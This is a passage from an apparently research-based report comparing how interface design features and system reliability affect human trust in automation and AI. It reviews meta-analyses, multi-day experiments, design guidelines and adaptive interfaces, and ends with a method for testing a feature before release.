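For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, but it would have to leave time for reading. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the consequence stated, so a ten-second countdown would often end before the user had decided. An undo option gives users more time, and software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) considered it when deciding what to permit. Undoing an action doesn't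 always reverse its effects, for example when an auditor has already seen the invoices.

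## How large and lasting the effects are compared with reliability

Most experiments on design vary only one or two features, so they can't show how much design features in general affect trust compared with reliability. Meta-analyses convert the results of many studies to a common scale and average them, which allows a rough comparison.

### What the meta-analyses found

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, sorted robot characteristics into two categories. Performance is how well a robot works, including its reliability, failure rate and false alarms. Attributes are what the robot is like, including its personality, how human-like it is and how close it is to the user. This second category only partly overlaps with the design features, since a robot's distance from the user isn't part of its appearance or manner.

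Some of the studies reported correlations (r) between a factor and trust. Others compared groups, and for these Hancock and colleagues calculated the difference in trust in standard deviations (d).

| Evidence | Factor | Studies | People | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations | Performance | 5 | 607 | r = 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| Correlations | Attributes | 5 | 686 | r = 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 |
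| Group comparisons | Performance | 2 | 554 | d = 0.71 | Not given |
| Group comparisons | Attributes | 8 | 1,119 | d = 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

If trust ratings follow a normal curve, a d of 0.71 means that a random person with the better robot reports more trust than a random person with the worse one about 69% of the time. For a d of 0.47 the figure is 63%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

Performance has a larger effect than attributes in both the correlations and the group comparisons. The correlations suggest that attributes hardly matter, while the group comparisons suggest that they matter about two thirds as much as performance.

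The group comparisons don't firmly establish that performance matters more than attributes, because the average for performance comes from only two studies. If their 554 participants formed two equal groups, sampling error alone would give an interval of about 0.54 to 0.88, which overlaps with the interval for attributes.

The effects of attributes also varied a lot between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.44 after allowing for sampling error. If they follow a normal curve around the average of 0.47, about one attribute in seven would lower trust. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular face or personality will affect trust.

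Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, extended this work from robots to automation in general. Thirty studies provided group comparisons and 16 provided correlations. Factors related to the automation had an average effect on trust of 0.53 standard deviations and a correlation with trust of 0.41. These figures combine the automation's reliability and design, so they don't show which matters more.

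Factors related to the user, such as personality, had an average effect of 0.49 in this analysis. The 2011 figure for robots was −0.02, from two studies. The two analyses cover different technologies, but a difference this large is a reason for caution about relying on an average of two studies. The 2011 figure for performance is also an average of two studies.

Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 65 articles about AI and found that reliability and anthropomorphism both significantly predicted trust. This doesn't show that their effects are equally large, since a significant effect can still be small. They expect the findings to help designers "elicit higher or lower levels of trust, as they require", which is a different aim from helping users trust the right outputs.

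Meta-analyses of human-like design give quite different estimates. *Talking body*, an experiment on the bodies and voices of artificial agents, cites two of them. One, of 78 studies with about 6,000 participants, found that human-like robots had a medium-sized positive effect on trust. The other, of 108 samples with about 11,000 people, covered robots, chatbots and other service agents and also found a positive effect. Yee and colleagues found a smaller effect of faces on trust ratings for automated systems, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.3. A robot's body may affect people more than a face on a screen does.

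### Why the comparison is imperfect

The size of an effect depends on how much the experimenter varied the factor. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* describes an experiment that varied a robot's competence and human-likeness separately. Competence raised the trust people expected to have in the robot by about 0.8 standard deviations, while human-likeness changed it by only about 0.1, which was not significant. This is good evidence that competence mattered more in that experiment, but a smaller difference in competence would have had a smaller effect, and making the robot more lifelike might have had a larger one.

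It can be more useful to measure a feature's effect on trust by the increase in reliability that would have the same effect. In Frison's simulator, an easy-to-use screen raised trust about as much as a six-percentage-point increase in vehicle detection would have, assuming trust rises steadily with detection. This estimate doesn't depend on how unreliable the experimenter made the worse car, but it applies only to that screen and task.

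Studies also differ in what they call trust. De Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles on trust in robots. Ten did not define trust, and nine measured it with questions written for the study. This affects comparisons between design and reliability, because some questions are more sensitive to faults and others to a kind voice.

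Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results more often than null ones, distorts small effects most. Suppose a friendlier voice raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations, and journals publish only significant increases. With 20 people in each group, an increase has to be about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, so every published estimate would be at least three times the true effect. If reliability has a true effect of 0.8, most experiments of that size will detect it, and the published average will be much closer to the truth. Publication bias therefore makes the effects of weak design features look closer in size to the effect of reliability than they are.

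Hancock and colleagues searched for dissertations and army reports as well as journal articles, which should reduce this problem, but they don't report testing for it.

### Correlations and randomised evidence

Researchers measure trust partly because they hope it will predict people's reliance on a system better than the system's reliability alone does. Trust can only do this if something besides reliability affects it. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, find this plausible but point out that the evidence has typically been limited to correlations between questionnaire answers and use of the automation.

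Such correlations are hard to interpret. Someone who likes a system may rate it highly on every question, whatever its design, and people may come to trust a system because they use it.

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers five studies of human-likeness. Four were factorial experiments with mixed results, including several that were null or conditional. The fifth surveyed people who already used a virtual assistant, and those who found it more human-like also trusted its integrity more. People who distrusted the assistant may have stopped using it before the survey, and those who remained may have seen it as more human-like because they had good experiences with it.

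Some evidence points the other way. Mao and colleagues' paper on AI translation cites a robot experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay in which anthropomorphism was one of the strongest predictors of both trust and compliance. However, a predictor can be either a feature the experimenter assigned at random or a participant's own rating of the robot, and such ratings are open to the same objection.

In their experiment with Reddit users, Mao and colleagues found that people who thought the assistant had many functions tended to find it intelligent (a standardised coefficient of 0.60), and people who found it intelligent tended to trust its ability (0.65). Yet displaying three functions instead of one had an effect of only 0.13 on perceived intelligence and 0.11 on trust in its ability, and neither effect was significant after correction for multiple tests.

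Part of this gap comes from multiplying effects that are each less than 1. The display had an effect of 0.40 on how many functions people thought the assistant had. Even if both correlations were entirely causal, the effect on trust in its ability would be 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.65, or about 0.16, and the experiment was too small to distinguish 0.11 from 0.16. So the result doesn't show that the correlations are spurious, but it does show that the design, which is all a designer can change, can have a weak effect on trust even when people's ratings are strongly correlated.

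The objection is much weaker for some other features. In randomised experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, for example, people were far more likely to use a forecasting model if they could adjust it. Lewis and colleagues are right about much of the evidence on human-likeness, but later experiments have shown that some features change reliance when the system's accuracy stays the same.

### Seven days with one fault

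Hancock and colleagues found that researchers almost always measured trust in robots once, after a single interaction, so the averages may reflect first impressions. Lewis and colleagues cite research in which faith in a system's future behaviour predicted trust better early than later, which suggests that people rely on general expectations until they have seen what the system can do.

*Trust Development and Explainability* (2024) followed people for longer. In the main study, 171 participants prepared for a quiz on each of seven working days using PLANT, a system that picked out the important parts of a text. Researchers told participants that algorithms produced the recommendations, but produced them themselves. Some participants could read a short description of how the algorithms worked. On the fourth day, PLANT recommended the wrong passages to about half of all participants, and those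 in this group who had the description also received an explanation of the fault.

On the first day, average trust was 86.2 out of 100 with the description and 85.0 without it. Among people whose system never failed, the description made no significant difference during the rest of the week either. The fault had a much larger effect. On the fourth day, trust averaged 74.4 among people who got the wrong passages and 86.7 among the others, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with about 0.1 for the description on the first day.

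The trust questionnaire favoured reliability because it included questions such as what percentage of the time PLANT had performed exactly as instructed. The description was also general and optional, so the study doesn't show that explaining each recommendation would have had so little effect.

By the fifth day, trust had mostly recovered, to 84.8 among people who received an explanation of the fault and 79.7 among those who did not (p = 0.19). The paper concludes that the explanation did not significantly restore trust. But trust rose more between the two days in the group with the explanation (p < 0.05), and this comparison tests recovery more directly. The two groups had similar averages over both days combined, so trust had probably also fallen further in the group with the explanation. The explanation may have alerted some people to a fault they would otherwise have missed.

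A longer version of the study, a seven-week pilot, largely failed, with only 13 of 75 participants staying to the end. People who find a system useless may be the first to leave, so trust can appear to last among those who remain.

Gupta, Bernstein and colleagues had 201 people search for housing in three sessions within a week, using a recommendation system that gave accurate or inaccurate advice. They found signs that trust develops slowly. If so, single-session experiments may understate the effect of reliability, because participants have had little chance to see how reliable the system is.

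### Why an effect fades or persists

A design feature's effect on trust can fade as users learn how reliable the system is. It can also last, either because users don't learn this or because the design hides errors. The rule for updating expected reliability shows how these cases differ.

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. People with a plain interface initially expect it to be right 70% of the time, people with a polished one expect 90%, and both groups weight that expectation as heavily as ten observed cases. The table shows the gap between the two groups' expectations, in percentage points. The last column shows the gap if people with the polished interface mistake half of the wrong outputs for correct ones, while people with the plain interface notice every error.

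| Outputs so far | Users see every result | Users see no results | Polish hides half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 40 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| 90 | 2 | 20 | 11 |

When users see every result, the effect of polish almost disappears after 90 outputs. When they see no results, the effect doesn't change, just as people who never saw the correct answers kept following a bad adviser. When polish hides errors, experience reduces the effect but never eliminates it. People with the polished interface keep expecting 90% reliability, and each new output seems to confirm it. Fluent text could have this kind of effect if readers catch clumsy mistakes but miss well-written ones.

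People may still be poorly calibrated after a gap in trust between two interfaces disappears. If neither interface revealed the system's errors, both groups would see an apparently perfect system and come to expect 100% reliability. An experimenter who compared only the two interfaces would find that the effect of design had faded.

The PLANT study fits the first column best. In interviews, some participants said that they had read the full text alongside the recommendations, and that this checking had strengthened their belief that the system was reliable. But the study can't show that the effect of design fades, because the description had no significant effect to begin with. Grishin and Gillan's website study can't show this either, because beauty made no difference over its four sessions.

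*Talking body* cites research in which a "smiling voice" increased trust in an artificial agent, and the increase lasted despite signs that the agent was untrustworthy. Giving users more information about results may not be enough to remove such an effect.

The effect of unreliability can also fade. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Moray in which trust in a system reached its lowest point after six trials and then gradually recovered, although the system kept producing faults. The operators may have learned to work around the faults, in which case some recovery was reasonable, or they may have got used to them.

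## Design recommendations and how well they have been tested

Hoff and Bashir's review gives designers practical advice on each of the five features. The table summarizes this advice and adds their goal for it and an example of the evidence.

| Feature | Advice | Example of the evidence | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Make automation more human-like, but consider users' age, gender, culture and personality | Pak et al. on a health app with a doctor's photograph | More trust |
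| Ease of use | Simplify the interface and make feedback easier to notice | Studies relating ease of use to trust ratings | More trust |
| Communication style | Make messages more polite and give on-screen characters a trustworthy look | Parasuraman and Miller's flight simulator | More trust |
| Transparency and feedback | Give accurate, continuous information about reliability, and explain early errors | Dzindolet and colleagues on spotting soldiers in photographs | Appropriate trust, and less rejection of good automation |
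| Level of control | Make highly automated systems more transparent, and find out how much control users prefer | Verberne and colleagues on descriptions of cruise control | More trust |

The recommendations are broader than the evidence for them. The doctor's photograph raised trust among younger people but not older ones. The flight simulator study tested the timing of messages as much as their politeness, and the people who rated the cruise control systems never drove with them. The advice on transparency also mixes two aims, matching trust to reliability and raising trust. Accurate information about reliability should lower trust in a poor system, but Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why an aid might err raised trust even when that trust was unwarranted.

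Lee and See published guidelines in 2004, which they called tentative. Hoff and Bashir recommend human-like features, but Lee and See tell designers to evaluate them carefully, because a conversational voice can create false expectations. They also recommend showing how a system's past performance depends on the situation. For example, a route planner could show that its arrival times were right on 95% of motorway trips but only 70% of trips through city centres, so drivers would know when to allow extra time.

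Lee and See suggest simplifying a system's algorithms so that users can understand them, and think that a simpler but less capable system may sometimes be better. In research they review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people relied on faulty automation if they already knew about the fault.

They give no figures for this trade-off, but an invented example shows when a simpler aid would be the better choice. Suppose a complex aid is right 90% of the time on a two-option task, and its users accept 85% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They end up right 80.5% of the time. A simpler aid is right only 85% of the time, but its users can follow its method, so they accept 95% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. They end up right 92% of the time, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer from the complex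 aid. If they accepted half of the simpler aid's wrong answers, they would be right only 88% of the time, and accepting every answer from the complex aid would be better.

### The case for and against raising trust

A developer can add a friendly face or a polite voice to any system, so any trust these features create doesn't depend on whether the system works. Trust based on accurate feedback does, because the feedback shows users when a system performs poorly.

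The main argument for raising trust anyway is that people underuse good automation when they trust it too little. Ekman (2020), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Automated Vehicles*, notes that people who trust an automated car too little may not use it, even if it drives more safely than they do. Lee and See also cite research in which people who started with an unreliable system still trusted and used it less after it improved, so a developer who has fixed a faulty product may need some way to get people to try it again.

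Suppose an automated car crashes once per million kilometres in clear weather and eight times in snow, while its owner would crash twice in clear weather and four times in snow. A friendlier voice persuades the owner to hand over more of the driving in all weathers. Each extra million kilometres of automated driving prevents one crash in clear weather but adds four in snow, so the voice makes driving safer if less than a fifth of the extra distance is in snow. If 5% is in snow, the voice prevents 0.75 crashes per million extra kilometres. A display that persuaded the owner to hand over only the clear-weather part of those trips would prevent 0.95. In this example, the voice achieves most of the possible benefit, even though it doesn't help the owner judge when to use the automation.

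That argument works only if the developer knows that people underuse the system and that the system outperforms them in most conditions. A developer who only wants more customers can use the same voice in a worse car. In R&D World's *Computerized aids that include person-like characteristics*, Pak explains the research's purpose: "we want people to trust and use only reliable aids". But the doctor's photograph changed people's opinion of an aid even though its reliability was the same, so a photograph can serve that purpose only if unreliable aids don't have one.

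Design features that raise trust can also lead people to check the automation less. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. They also warn that photographs added to win trust can make an interface harder to use and strike some people as manipulative. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, warns that people may find very human-like robots eerie.

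### Tests of whole packages

Designers usually follow several recommendations at once, but tests of single features can't show how those features work together. Ekman argues that people perceive a car's signals, including the way it drives, as a single whole, so developers need to consider the signals' combined effect.

Zieglmeier and Lehene (2021), in *Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces*, drew advice from about 200 publications and applied it to a dashboard showing who had accessed a person's data. One version followed the advice, with readable buttons, consistent colours, a description of its functions and a choice of colour schemes. The other ignored it, with low-contrast text and colours that changed after login. Twelve people tried both and answered ten questions on a seven-point scale.

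Median answers to the five questions about trust and faith in the system averaged 1.8 points higher for the version that followed the design recommendations. The largest increase, 2.5 points, was for a statement about believing the system's advice without being certain it was correct. Zieglmeier and Lehene treat this as a success, but with an unreliable system it would be a sign of overtrust. They didn't test whether participants could tell good advice from bad. All 12 participants also saw the better version first, which may have made the second look worse. The second version was designed to put people off, and few real products are that bad.

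Zieglmeier and Lehene leave out ways of improving a system's performance, because these usually require changes beyond the interface. They recommend telling users about security measures, such as encryption, but acknowledge that this doesn't change what the software does. They defend this by arguing that lay people often can't verify a system's properties and have to trust someone. They also report that text seems more credible than human-like or spoken interfaces, which conflicts with Hoff and Bashir's advice on appearance.

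Microsoft has published guidelines for AI products that put more weight on limits and control. They include helping users understand how often a system may make mistakes, timing interruptions around the user's task, and making unwanted services easy to dismiss. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, compared people's views of products that followed or violated such guidelines, with the AI performing either well or badly. Varying performance was a good choice, but the surveys measured impressions, so they can't show whether following a guideline helps people reject wrong outputs.

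Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested reliance more directly in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* by comparing three interventions meant to improve how people use advice from a language model. One added a disclaimer, another highlighted uncertain parts of the text, and the third left the final answer implicit so that people had to work it out from the advice. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in images, first alone and then again after seeing the model's advice. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

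Combining two recommended features may also bring no extra benefit. In an experiment with a 75% reliable aid for choosing uncrewed vehicles, Tatasciore and colleagues combined fuller displays of the aid's reasoning with its confidence in each recommendation. When the aid reported low confidence, people rejected more of its wrong advice but also accepted less of its correct advice, and they took longer to decide. Showing confidence had no net benefit, and the fuller display of reasoning didn't change how people responded to the confidence information.

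### Designs that adapt to the user

An adaptive interface is designed to distinguish people who trust a system too much from those who trust it too little, whereas a fixed interface treats them the same. The system first estimates the user's trust, usually from behaviour such as accepting or rejecting its advice, and compares this estimate with how much reliance the situation warrants. It then adjusts what it shows, perhaps by adding detail or prompting the user to reconsider, and updates its estimate after the user's next decision.

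Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a system of this kind for a simulated military mission. Participants searched 15 buildings, half of which were likely to contain gunmen. Before each search, a robot scouted the building and recommended light or heavy armour. The robot was right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but participants wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen.

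Even in this simple task, the robot's reliability alone doesn't determine how far people should rely on it. When it reports no gunmen, there is a 30% chance that it is wrong, so light armour adds an average of 3 + 0.3 × 20, or 9 seconds, while heavy armour adds only 7. Someone who sees only the recommendation should therefore wear heavy armour every time, even though the robot is usually right. Light armour is worth the risk only if the chance of gunmen is below 20%.

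Participants could better estimate that chance from the fuller displays. The plainest display gave only the robot's report and recommendation. A second added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors detected, and the fullest also included seven thermal images that participants could inspect.

Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to build a model that estimates trust from whether someone accepts the robot's advice, and workload from how long they take. In this model, people with high trust accept the advice 98% of the time, and those with low trust almost never do. New users start with an 87% chance of high trust. If trust stayed the same between decisions, a single rejection would cut that to about 13% by Bayes' rule. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the person's latest decision, and the model can't distinguish someone who rejects the advice out of distrust from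 someone who rejects it because they have spotted a gunman in the images.

The system then chose the display with the best predicted balance between good decisions and speed. It never showed the thermal images when the researchers gave the two equal weight, but when they gave good decisions much more weight, it showed the images to people whose trust seemed very high.

In trials with another 197 people, participants made the best decisions when the images were always shown, but they decided faster with the plainer displays. The adaptive versions fell between the plainest and fullest displays in both accuracy and speed, so designers could use them to choose a compromise between the two. Showing the images for a random half of the buildings might also have produced results in between. Akash and colleagues didn't test this, so it is unclear how much the estimates of trust contributed.

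*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested prompts instead. In an online experiment, 116 people looked for potholes with a simulated drone that was less reliable in some weather. They chose whether to inspect each place themselves or leave it to the drone. If someone kept relying on the drone when they would do better by hand, the method treated this as overtrust and prompted them to reconsider. The prompts significantly improved calibration when people overtrusted the drone.

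This result is more encouraging, but the method requires an estimate of how well both the drone and the user would perform at that moment. Weather made this estimate fairly easy in the simulation. A chatbot would need a way to detect when its answers are wrong in order to time the prompt, and if it had one, displaying its confidence with every answer might work as well.

Sheridan proposes automation that builds a model of each user from past interactions. It could suggest a simpler display, or disable some options for a user who seems likely to make a mistake. Sheridan gives no data for this proposal and leaves open whether the system should explain its reasons. An explanation seems important, since a user who doesn't know why a display has become sparser may assume there is less to check.

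### Testing a feature before release

A developer can test a feature with the same methods that researchers use:

1. Decide how much worse it is to accept a wrong output than to reject a right one.
2. Collect outputs with known answers, including convincing mistakes that the system really makes.
3. Randomly assign people like the intended users to the old or new interface, and show both groups the same outputs. Reveal the correct answers only if users would normally learn them.
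4. Record how often people accept right and wrong outputs, and calculate d′ and c. Also record how long they take and whether they check anything.
5. Repeat the test with a less reliable version of the system.
6. In a further test, let reliability fall partway through and see how quickly people notice.

The number of wrong outputs largely determines how big the test has to be. The developer needs about 350 judgements of wrong outputs for each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of wrong outputs that people accept. If each person judges eight wrong outputs, 350 judgements require about 45 people per interface. But one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so the developer may need perhaps 75.

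If a system is right 95% of the time, each person would have to judge 160 outputs to see eight wrong ones. A set of 40 outputs with eight mistakes is more practical, but frequent mistakes make people more cautious. A longer test at the normal error rate, even with fewer people, can show whether they become careless when mistakes are rare.

Lee and See's review gives a good reason to test more than one level of reliability. Trust may drop sharply once reliability falls below a certain point, but studies have put that point at 90%, 70% and 60%, depending on the system and the task, so a test at one level could miss the drop. The order of the levels also matters, because people who start with a reliable system keep more of their trust when it gets worse, as happens when an update introduces new errors.

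If the new interface raises d′ at each level without slowing people down much, the developer has good grounds to release it. If it only makes people more willing to accept outputs, the developer should calculate the reliability below which the interface does more harm than good, release it only if the system's reliability is safely above that threshold, and test the system again after every update.
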